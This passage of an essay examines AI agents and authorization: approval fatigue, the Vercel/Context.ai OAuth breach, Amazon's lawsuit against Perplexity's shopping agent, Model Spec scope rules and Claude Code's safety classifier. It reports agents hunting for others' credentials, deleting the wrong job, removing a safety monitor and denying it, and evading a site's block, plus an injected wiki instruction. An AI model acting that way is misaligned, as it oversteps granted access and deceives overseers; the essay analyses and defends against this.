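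The timing of people's clicks also points to habituation. Chrome's most common connection error came from certificates whose issuer the browser didn't trust. People continued past it 82% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. For the less common error of an expired certificate, people continued 57% of the time, and half of those clicks came within 2.7 seconds, which still isn't long enough to read much.

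*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) found in a three-week field experiment that people heeded permission warnings much less as the weeks went on. The decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing. Because the experiment followed the same people over time, it suggests that repetition itself reduces attention, which Anthropic's comparison between different testers can't establish.

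### Independent studies of agents

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, both consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability. Independent studies have found that many people don't read prompts, but differ on how bad the problem is.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of participants believed they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of a new kind of permission prompt, only three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. People probably describe themselves too favorably in surveys, as Bullee's survey about office keys showed. Even so, the gap between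 the 47.7% who say they read carefully and the 13.6% who caught a dangerous command is large enough to suggest that careful reading often isn't enough, or that the testers were unusually careless.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much higher refusal rate. The 113 participants worked outside the software industry and supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the task required, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action refused about 60% of these unnecessary actions.

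Several differences from Anthropic's experiment could explain this. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, such as "buy a lounge pass", and included the amount of money or the data involved. There were only 18 prompts, so people had little time to get used to them. Seven of the 18 were for unwanted actions, compared with one in a whole session of Anthropic's experiment, which gave people more reason to stay alert.

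Carelessness doesn't explain all of the 40% of unrequested actions that people approved. Of 34 people, 30 approved the assistant's request to call the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because the call seemed helpful. Excluding that request, people refused about two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, but users can reasonably decide they want something they hadn't asked for.

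When an agent's mistakes are hard to see, people can feel that they are paying attention and still miss them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced errors. Participants readily spotted errors that made a test fail but often missed those that didn't, and they stayed confident in their work. In an earlier round of interviews, one person said that an AI citing an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". The experiment tested code rather than permission prompts, but the same problem applies. A command that copies a password to the wrong place may produce no error message, so the user who approved it thinks it went fine and learns nothing from the mistake.

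### Fewer and clearer prompts

If most prompts concern harmless actions, the obvious solution is for the agent to stop asking about those. Suppose a session has 100 prompts and one is for a dangerous action. If the agent could safely take 90 of the harmless actions without asking, one in ten of the remaining prompts would be for a dangerous action, and users would have much more reason to read them. One way to do this is to let the agent edit files inside a sandbox without asking, if the sandbox is set up properly.

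Developers also have ways to oversee an agent besides permission prompts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who also set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Reviewing afterwards is fine for an edit that the programmer can undo, but actions that could leak a password or delete a database still need some control beforehand because a later review would come too late.

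Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Yan randomly assigned most participants to one of three ways of controlling the assistant, then recruited more people for the group that set its own rules.

| How the assistant got permission | Average number of prompts | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| An AI model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 54% |
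| The user set rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

People who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the assistant asked to do something beyond the task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action.

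The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because people who chose "never" didn't see those prompts, leaving a more permissive group to answer them. But rule-setters also blocked less overreach in total, even counting everything their "never" rules stopped. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's result suggests that asking people to write their own rules is a poor substitute for good defaults. It doesn't show that cutting prompts is useless, since 18 prompts are too few to wear most people down.

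Another approach is to limit the damage from careless approvals. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system called ConLeash, in which "Always Allow" applies only within a set boundary, such as a folder. In the ordinary version, the same button gave unlimited use of the tool. ConLeash prompts the user again only when the agent tries to go outside the boundary. The study had just 16 participants, too few to show how well this works in general, but the idea is sound because it protects people who don't read the prompt. It would also keep permission to run one Python test from covering every Python program.

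Some prompts will still need a person's judgement, and they should explain what an action will do instead of just showing the command. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends asking which files, accounts or computers a command affects, whether it uses a broad pattern that could match too much, and whether the user can undo it. It also suggests checking whether the command could reveal a password, and whether the agent could get the same information without changing anything. Someone facing a hundred prompts won't ask these questions each time, so the prompt should answer as many of them as possible. For the request to clean up old branches, the prompt could read, "Delete 14 branches from the shared server. Other people may be using them."

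The software should work out a command's effects itself where it can, for example by listing the branches that match the command, because an agent describing those effects may repeat the misunderstanding that led to the dangerous command. For a script like setup.py, it may be impossible to write an accurate short description without first running the program in a sandbox.

Making dangerous prompts look different would also help, as long as they are rare. If every prompt looked urgent, people would presumably learn to ignore them all. Vance and colleagues' changing warnings kept people's attention for longer, but a new colour doesn't help someone who can't understand the command.

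Saying no should also be easy. Claude Code lets users refuse a command and suggest a safer alternative, which the handbook says is often the quickest way to continue. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. Without that distinction, the user may approve a questionable command to avoid stopping the work, or refuse it and then see the agent try something similar.

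Agents could also use people's past decisions to learn which actions they want to approve. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied whether people's choices could be used to automate permissions. But its participants first answered questions about privacy and saw a warning with every decision, so they were probably more careful than someone clicking through prompts at work. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve a request just to get rid of it. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so an agent that learned from those approvals might wrongly infer that users want to allow almost any action.

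## Consent from someone who does not own the system

A programmer who approves a bad command on their own laptop is at least entitled to make that decision. This is less clear when the approval gives access to something that belongs partly to someone else, such as an employer's documents or a shop's computers. In a security breach at the cloud company Vercel, and in the events behind Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, people willingly let an AI tool use their valid accounts. Access did not depend on politeness in either case, but it is unclear whether those people were entitled to grant it on their own.

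### How one service gets into another

OAuth is the standard way to let one online service act in another without giving it a password. Before it became common, a website that wanted to import someone's contacts often asked for their email password, which opened everything else in the account too. The current version, OAuth 2.0, dates from 2012. Suppose an employee wants an AI tool to make slides from documents in a Google work account:

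1. The tool sends the employee's browser to Google with a list of the permissions it wants, which OAuth calls scopes. One scope might cover reading the calendar, and another might cover reading, sending and deleting email.
2. The employee signs in at Google, which shows a consent screen with the tool's name and a description of the scopes.
3. If the employee clicks "Allow", Google issues an access token, which typically lasts about an hour, and often a refresh token, which the tool can trade for new access tokens.
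4. The tool stores these tokens on its own servers, as Agarwal (2026) explains in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*, and presents one whenever it wants something from the account.
5. The tool can keep doing this until somebody revokes the grant, either the employee in the account's settings or an administrator on the company's behalf.

Notetakers usually connect to a calendar in the same way, which is how a forgotten link can keep sending bots to meetings.

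OAuth does well on two of the four conditions for sanctioned access. The grant names a particular tool, and the scopes limit what the tool can do. It does less well on time, because a refresh token can outlast the task by months. The consent screen alone does not establish that the person has the authority to grant access. Google checks that the person clicking is the account holder, but the employer has to add its own check on whether staff may connect outside tools.

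### "Allow All" at Vercel

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. In April 2026, it disclosed that an intruder had got into some of its internal systems through an AI tool that one of its employees used. The tool came from a small company called Context.ai. The table reconstructs the intrusion from Vercel's security bulletin (2026) and Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026).

| When | What happened | Who reports it |
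|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Context.ai released an office suite whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications | Context.ai |
| Some time later | At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions | Context.ai, with the caution "it appears" |
| By March 2026 | An intruder got into Context.ai's cloud servers and probably took some users' OAuth tokens | Context.ai |
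| March or April 2026 | The intruder used this access to get into the employee's Google work account | Both companies |
| Soon afterwards | The intruder moved from there to the employee's Vercel account, then to an internal system, and read some customers' environment variables | Vercel |

Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include the passwords and keys it uses for other services. Vercel's customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which stops anyone from reading it back. The intruder read variables that customers had not marked this way. Vercel calls these "non-sensitive", but they could still contain secrets, and Vercel told customers to replace any keys, tokens or database passwords among them.

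The two statements agree on the main steps but differ in emphasis, and each company had an obvious reason to emphasize the other's role. Context.ai says that Vercel wasn't its customer and that Vercel's settings seem to have let the employee grant such broad permissions. Vercel describes the compromise of Context.ai but doesn't mention the "Allow All" grant or its own settings.

Neither explains how the intruder got from a Google token to a Vercel login. Someone who can read a person's email can often request a login link or a password reset, but nobody has confirmed that this happened. Trend Micro, a security company, keeps a timeline that separates confirmed steps from rumours. It labels as unverified a claim that someone linked to the ShinyHunters hacking group was selling Vercel's data. It also lists one customer's report that OpenAI warned them on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's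 announcement, about a leaked key.

Yagub Rahimov, the chief executive of Polygraf AI, summed up the breach for SecurityBrief UK: "One employee. One AI app. 'Allow All.'" That is unfair to the employee, because the click did no damage until Context.ai lost the token, and the intruder would have found much less if customers had marked their keys as sensitive. Rahimov is right that a thief with a valid token doesn't need the password or the second factor that many accounts require, because the employee supplied both when signing in.

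We don't know why the employee clicked "Allow All." Agarwal writes that the employee granted every permission the tool requested, so they may only have accepted the screen as it came. Convenience or trust in the tool seems a likelier reason than courtesy. The employee may also have believed that the company had no objection. Neither statement mentions a rule against connecting outside tools, and someone who can sign up with a work account without being blocked could reasonably assume that the employer allows it. Vercel would then be an owner that hadn't decided whether to allow access, like the building owners who let residents receive deliveries but never thought about robots.

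### What an approval rule would have changed

Google lets a company's administrator block every outside app they haven't approved. With that setting on, the employee would have been blocked and told to ask for approval. Without approval, Context.ai would never have held a token for Vercel's documents and email, and the intruder would have needed another way in. The theft at Context.ai would still have happened, and Vercel warns in its bulletin that it potentially affected hundreds of the tool's users at many organisations.

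An administrator would have been better placed than the employee to notice that a tool for making slides was requesting access to much more than documents, and could have insisted on fewer scopes or a separate account with nothing important in it. The administrator might still have approved the tool, since neither statement suggests that Context.ai looked dangerous in 2025.

Approval also gives the company a list of connected tools. According to SecurityBrief UK, such connections often stay active long after they are set up, largely invisible to the security team. However, a list alone would probably not have protected Vercel. Context.ai found the break-in in March and notified one customer it believed was affected, but it learned about the stolen tokens only in April, partly from Vercel. An administrator can't cancel a token in response to a warning that hasn't arrived. Refusing the connection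 or narrowing its scope would have worked without a warning.

Such a rule makes staff wait, and some will instead sign up with a personal account and upload the documents by hand, which the employer can't see. An administrator who gets dozens of requests a week may become habituated to them, as programmers do. It would make sense to automatically allow harmless scopes, such as a name and email address for signing in, and send only requests for broad access to a person.

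### A shopping agent that Amazon did not want

Vercel clearly had the right to decide who could use its own Google documents. It is harder to say who can grant access to a customer's account at an online shop, because the customer and the shop both have some claim to it.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. A customer who is logged in to Amazon can tell it to find and buy a kettle. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, by Judge Smith (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on how to navigate the shop.

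Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's shop, and it later repeated this. The companies disagreed over the user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself. Perplexity declined to use one that would reveal the agent and let Amazon block it. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it within 24 hours. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string to get around the block.

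In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop Comet's visits, Amazon (2025) complained about both shopping and security. It said, for example, that Comet didn't offer customers the option of adding an item to a delivery already on its way, and that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Amazon sued a few days later, calling Comet's visits a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). The comparison leaves out the customers, who had access to their own accounts and chose to let Comet use it.

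Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and of threatening users' freedom to choose their own assistants. According to Mondaq, it also argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling. Amazon has a commercial interest, since it launched its own AI agents in 2025. That is a reason to ask for evidence for its security complaints, though it doesn't make them false.

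### The jewellery in the bank

Amazon relied heavily on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Power Ventures ran a website that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. It offered users rewards for inviting others and, with their permission, had messages about the promotion sent to their friends through Facebook. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power continued.

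Facebook sued Power Ventures under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The court decided that Power had reason to think the users' permission was enough until Facebook's cease-and-desist letter arrived, but that it was liable for continuing to access Facebook's computers after that.

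To explain why, the 2016 opinion gives the example of someone who wants to borrow a friend's jewellery from a safe deposit box. The friend agrees and lends the key, but the borrower brings a shotgun to the bank, which throws them out and bans them. The friend's permission doesn't entitle the borrower to go back in, because they need permission from both the friend, who controls the box, and the bank, which controls the building. In the same way, Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook.

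The comparison explains the rule well but makes it look easier than it is, because any bank may turn away a person with a shotgun. It is less obvious that the bank could turn away a polite borrower because it wanted customers to come in person and see its loan advertisements.

### Three rulings in 2026

Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco followed *Power Ventures* in March 2026, after indicating at a hearing that the case was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data the agents had obtained, Mondaq reports. *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, warned website owners and makers of agents that a customer's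 permission might not protect an agent on a site that prohibits it.

The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and three of its judges overturned it on 4 August.

The judges based their decision on who had accessed Amazon's computers, not on consent. The law applies only to someone who "accesses" a computer, and they concluded that the customer had done so, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the shop's website. Amazon replied that Safari passively displays pages, while the Assistant acts by itself on directions from Perplexity's servers. Smith didn't fully accept either comparison, but noted that Perplexity's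 computers never communicated directly with Amazon's. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity, helped establish this with a technical account.

In effect, the judges saw the Assistant as a tool that the customer uses. Amazon sees it as a third party that takes instructions from another company and that the customer lets into the system. On the judges' view, the customer isn't letting anyone else in, so the question of whether customers may do so doesn't arise.

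The judges also worried that if Perplexity had broken the act, Amazon's customers might be guilty of helping. They doubted that Congress had wanted to make it a crime to shop with an AI tool. The act is mainly a criminal law, so courts read its ambiguities in the defendant's favour.

The lawyer Kieran McCarthy had called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to AI agents, and in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) he presents the appeal ruling as agreement with him. His criticism seems harsh. Chesney's order was short and skipped over who had accessed the computers, but the Ninth Circuit had skipped the same question in *Power Ventures*, where, as Smith admits, it assumed that Power had accessed Facebook's computers.

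*Power Ventures* therefore still stands, and applies to a company that itself enters a site on a user's behalf. An agent that uses a browser on its maker's servers, rather than on the customer's laptop, would look much more like *Power*. If courts take that view, carrying out the same request to buy a kettle could be lawful or unlawful depending on where the browser runs. That is an odd basis for deciding whose permission matters, and most customers wouldn't know where their agent's browser runs.

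On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona (2026). A software industry group supported the request, arguing that the judges had ignored evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant and had left "profound uncertainty" about when a company is responsible for its agent's actions (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

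Amazon then filed a revised complaint in the district court, where the case continues. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. The accusation could matter a great deal, because Smith expressly left open what would happen if new facts showed that Perplexity controlled the Assistant closely enough to enter Amazon's servers itself. There appears to have been no ruling on the revised complaint by early December 2026. The courts therefore haven't finally decided whether Comet may shop at Amazon, only that the arguments Amazon made don't entitle it to an order against Comet in the meantime.

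### Whose consent is needed?

Leaving the wording of the act aside, the disagreement comes down to a few premises:

1. The account is the customer's. The customer may look at its contents, spend their own money through it and get help with it.
2. The servers are Amazon's. Amazon may set conditions on who uses them and how.
3. The customer has agreed to let the Assistant shop, and Amazon has refused.
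4. An agent that shops through an account is a separate visitor, and not just the customer's way of using the account.

Both companies could accept most of this, perhaps with objections to the details. They disagree about whether the agent is a separate visitor. If it is, the *Power Ventures* rule seems right, and the agent needs permission from both the customer and Amazon. Otherwise, the customer already has the necessary permission, and Amazon is trying to choose which software the customer uses.

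The user-choice argument is strongest when we compare the Assistant with software that people already use. A blind customer's screen reader reads the whole page and helps to press the buttons. Password managers fill in credentials, and browser extensions hide advertisements. These tools have never needed each shop's approval. If they did, a large shop could decide which browsers its customers used, or admit its own agent and refuse everyone else's. A customer might prefer an agent that ignores sponsored products because the shop's own agent wouldn't.

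The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), a brief filed jointly with the American Civil Liberties Union, warns that Amazon's reading of criminal law would discourage public-interest journalism and research, because reporters and academics also use automated tools to see what platforms show people.

Amazon's evidence of harm was also thin. It said the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, but that would mostly hurt customers who chose to use it. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. The act requires a loss of at least $5,000 for a lawsuit, and Chesney had accepted that Amazon spent well over that responding to Comet. But the examples were the hours its employees spent detecting and blocking the agent, so the loss came from Amazon's refusal as much as from the agent's visits.

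Yet the Assistant differs from a screen reader in ways that matter to Amazon. It chooses where to click with the help of another company's servers, which receive screenshots of the customer's private account. If it orders forty kettles by mistake, Amazon has to deal with the returns. Customers can accept risks to their own data and money, but they can't accept risks on Amazon's behalf. An account is also largely permission to use Amazon's computers on terms the customer agreed to, much as a tenant's badge is permission to use a door, so customers don't own their accounts the way they own what they buy.

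The customer's consent is necessary, and it should usually be enough for software that only helps them use the site. A shop has a more reasonable claim to a say when the agent can spend money under another company's direction. User choice also doesn't seem to justify hiding the agent. Customers can choose an assistant without hiding it from the shop, although in practice a shop that can recognise the agent can refuse it. That makes Perplexity's reluctance to identify its agent understandable, but someone who avoids being recognised because they expect a refusal knows that the other party hasn't agreed.

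Smith notes that the August ruling doesn't prevent Amazon from writing its refusal into its contract with customers. Amazon did something similar with Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. According to Constantin, people who sent Muse to shop on Amazon in September 2026 began to see a message that an unauthorized agent was breaching the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

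An Amazon spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for an app that advertises the restaurant's menu to the public, but it fits less well when someone who already has a table asks a friend to order for them. Relying on contract also shifts the pressure from the agent's maker to the customer, who has broken the conditions by shopping this way, probably without ever having read them.

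### Letting a site recognise an agent

Amazon's engineers can only guess which visitors are agents if the agents don't identify themselves, and a user-agent string is weak evidence because any software can send any text. A digital signature is much harder to fake. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a known web address. With each request, the agent sends a signature made with the private key, which covers the site's name and an expiry time, among other things. The site looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature. Other software can copy the agent's name but can't produce its signature, and a copied signature doesn't work at a different site or after it expires.

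The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024. In 2025 it set up a working group called Web Bot Auth to adapt signatures to bots and agents. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify software agents, control what they may do and record their actions, using existing standards such as OAuth where possible.

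A site that can recognise agents can set different rules for each, instead of letting everyone in or shutting everyone out. Amazon could let one company's agent compare prices but not buy, and block another company's agent that had mishandled passwords. It would also be less likely to make mistakes, such as blocking a customer just because their browser behaves oddly.

Signing Comet's requests would be difficult in practice because Comet runs on customers' own computers. If every copy contained the same private key, somebody would soon extract it, and any program could then impersonate Comet. Perplexity could give each copy its own key or have its servers sign the requests. The second option might suit Amazon's lawyers because it would involve Perplexity more directly in each visit.

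A valid signature shows who operates the agent. It doesn't show that the customer sent it, or what the customer wanted it to do. OAuth can supply that part if the site takes part. Comet would send the customer to a consent screen at Amazon, where the customer could allow it to search, fill a basket and spend up to $50 until Friday. Amazon would then issue a token that worked for nothing else. An OAuth extension from 2020 lets a token name both the customer and the software acting for them, so the order history could show which of them bought the kettle. Another extension, from 2023, ties a token to a private key, so a thief who takes only the token can't use it. (This would have helped against the theft at Context.ai only if the keys had been somewhere the intruder couldn't reach.)

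Under such a system the customer and Amazon would both have agreed, which would satisfy *Power Ventures* wherever the browser runs. But Amazon would have to agree to issue the token. Signatures make a site's decision easier to enforce even if it is unfair, and a small developer may find it harder than Meta to get onto a large shop's list of approved agents. A customer whose shop refuses every agent but its own would still have to shop by hand or go elsewhere. Whether a dominant shop should be free to do this is a question for competition law.

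## Agents that turn down access they were not entitled to

Signed requests and narrow tokens help an owner keep an agent out, but they don't help when a resident is already holding the door or when the agent finds a working password in a file it can read. In those cases the agent has to turn down the access itself, and the four conditions for sanctioned access can be made into a procedure for deciding when to do so.

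### Going in, asking or declining

An agent that gets an offer of access, or stumbles on some, could work through these steps:

1. Identify the owner of the building, account or system. A good clue is who could cancel the access.
2. Check whether the person offering access has the owner's authority to admit others.
3. Check whether the permission covers this agent, this task and this time.
4. If all of that holds, use the access for the task and then give it up. If the owner has already refused, decline. If the answer is unclear, ask the owner or someone the owner has put in charge, and stay out in the meantime.

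A good guess about what an owner would allow isn't permission, though an agent that predicts people well might act on one and go in without asking. OpenAI makes a similar point about users in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the October 2026 version, which says a model shouldn't treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

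Predictions can still help an agent choose between asking for access and declining it. Let *p* be the chance that the owner says yes, *V* the time that access would save and *A* the time it takes to ask, including the owner's time. Asking is worthwhile if *p* × *V* is greater than *A*. If a courier robot would lose ten minutes by using the lockers and asking takes two, it should ask when the chance of a yes is above 20%, and otherwise go straight to the lockers. Even a high *p* does not justify going in without an answer.

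### The held door

At the apartment building where couriers have to use the lockers on the street, a resident holds the door for the robot. The owner has already refused to let couriers in, so the robot should decline without asking anybody. It could say, "Thank you, but couriers have to use the lockers here," and back away so that the resident can let go of the door. Giving the reason makes the refusal less of a snub and reminds the resident of the rule.

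If a building's owner allows deliveries but has never thought about robots, it is unclear whether even a resident who orders food may let a delivery robot in. The robot's operator could settle this by asking the owner once, before the first delivery. Until the owner answers, the customer can collect the food at the entrance. If a neighbour holds the door while the customer is still upstairs, the robot should stay outside and message the customer.

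A robot needs some engineering to be able to decline access. FRAME's mail robot judged doors by whether they were open wide enough, and a robot that drives wherever there is room will go through a held door without deciding to accept the offer. Its map needs to treat the threshold as closed until permission is on record, either from the robot's own door credential or from the operator's agreement with the owner. If someone helpful gets the robot inside anyway, it should leave and tell its operator.

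### The colleague's password

Suppose an employee asks a coding agent to update a sales report from the company's database, and the agent's login fails. While looking for the cause, the agent opens a settings file in a shared folder and finds a password belonging to a colleague, Priya.

The employer owns the database, and an administrator decides who may use it. Nobody has offered the agent access. A password left in a readable file isn't an offer, and Priya's permission covers only Priya. The agent shouldn't even test the password, because a successful test would be an unauthorised login.

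The failed login may be a fault, or the administrator may have ended the agent's access, as a company cancels a contractor's badge when the contractor leaves. An agent that looks for another way in could be overriding a refusal.

The agent should report the error, suggest that the employee ask the administrator for a new login, and continue with the parts of the report that don't need the database. It should also mention that Priya's password is readable, without repeating the password, so she can change it.

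The employee may reply, "Just use Priya's." An employee who says this is much like the resident holding the door. The employee can decide what goes into the report but has no authority to lend out Priya's login, and Priya probably doesn't either. If the administrator instead gives the agent a login that can only read the sales tables and expires on Friday, the agent meets all four conditions and can finish the job.

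Agents doing real work have gone wrong at this point. In one incident Anthropic describes, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and started searching settings files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to someone else. Both agents treated a missing permission or detail as another problem to solve.

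### What developers write down

OpenAI added a rule about staying within an agreed scope to the Model Spec in September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare the model to a consultant whose client has agreed to a scope of work. The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) requires the model and the user to share an understanding of which sub-goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or access along the way, and when it must stop and ask. The model must keep to that scope even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest, but it may ask for a wider one.

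In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model lists its assumptions, including a $4,000 budget, the use of the user's saved travel account and a 24-hour deadline, and asks the user to confirm them. OpenAI also requires every scope to have a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. If the agent passes work to other agents, the same limits apply to them.

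This covers the agent, the task and the time well, but it handles authority less well, because the person who can approve a wider scope is the original user or developer, who may not own the system. If the employee approves the use of Priya's password, the agent has stayed within its agreed scope even though the employer hasn't agreed to anything. Other rules in the Spec weigh against using the password, since the model shouldn't gather credentials as a goal of its own and should consider the preferences of third parties. Still, a direct instruction to check who owns the system would be clearer than relying on the model to combine these rules correctly.

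An example about a company wiki has the same gap. A user asks the model to follow the IT department's new security procedures, but someone has tampered with the page and added an instruction to give outside accounts administrative access. OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask the user to confirm. Stopping is right, but the user may know no more than the model about what the IT department wants. It would be safer for one of them to contact the department outside the wiki, just as a help desk should call an employee back on a number it already has.

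OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. In a new note, OpenAI tells the model not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. Read broadly, this covers an agent that can't open a door and persuades a passer-by to open it. But OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority, which nobody can override, to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regretted this, though according to an AI model consulted for the comparison, it changed little in practice. The change could matter when the side effects fall on an owner who isn't the user.

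The new version also gives more guidance on when permission carries over. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. The model also shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference unless the user says so. Applied to access, this rule would keep an agent from treating permission to use a password once as permission to use it every month.

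Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so the model doesn't learn from them what to do in hard cases. The changed bank details may be one of these, since almost anyone would find them suspicious. A harder example would have a friendly colleague say, "Use my login, everyone does."

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, puts less weight on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec. Good character might help a model decide what to do at a door that no rule mentions, where a rule about passwords might not. But an owner can't inspect a model's character the way they can inspect a written scope with a spending limit and an expiry time. OpenAI has also moved some way towards judgement, which *An updated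 Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need in situations their instructions don't address.

Models don't always follow written rules. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec, and used the same words a year later. The week before the new version of the Spec came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

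### Does trained restraint carry over?

Developers can also train a model to decline such access. But a model that has learned not to use Priya's password may not recognise a held door or an administrator's account left open on a screen as the same kind of problem.

Evidence is mixed on whether such lessons carry over. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that some do. After they trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, the models almost stopped misbehaving in a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well also helped. Training on cases close to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

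If the same is true of access, training a model on thousands of examples of passwords in settings files might produce a model that does well only in that case. Explaining to the model why access belongs to the owner might work better. But Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some methods can carry over, while Lindsey describes what often happens.

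Neither account is about borrowed credentials. Anthropic's incident log shows that agents sometimes look for them, but not how often. The check described below has at least been tested on real cases of agents doing more than users had allowed, but the test measures how well the check stops those actions. An agent that often attempted them would still score well if the check caught them.

Researchers could easily test agents directly. They could give an agent a task, make its login fail, leave a colleague's password where the agent will find it, and count how often it uses the password, asks for help or stops. In half of the trials, the password could come with a note from the colleague inviting anyone to use it. An agent that uses the password only when the note is there is checking whether someone offered access, but not whether that person was entitled to offer it. To see whether the restraint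 carries over to physical access, the researchers could then have the same model control a simulated courier robot and have a resident hold the door for it.

### A check outside the agent

Because rules and training can fail, developers also add checks that the agent doesn't control. The best-documented one is Claude Code's auto mode, the automatic check that Anthropic compared with paid testers. It works as follows:

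1. Claude can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files in the project folder, because the programmer can review those changes later.
2. Most other actions, such as running a command or fetching a web page, go to the separate AI model that can block them, called a classifier.
3. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same information again, this time reasoning through it.
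4. If the classifier still blocks the action, Claude gets the reason, along with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets ordinary permission prompts again. If the agent is running where it can't show prompts, the session ends.

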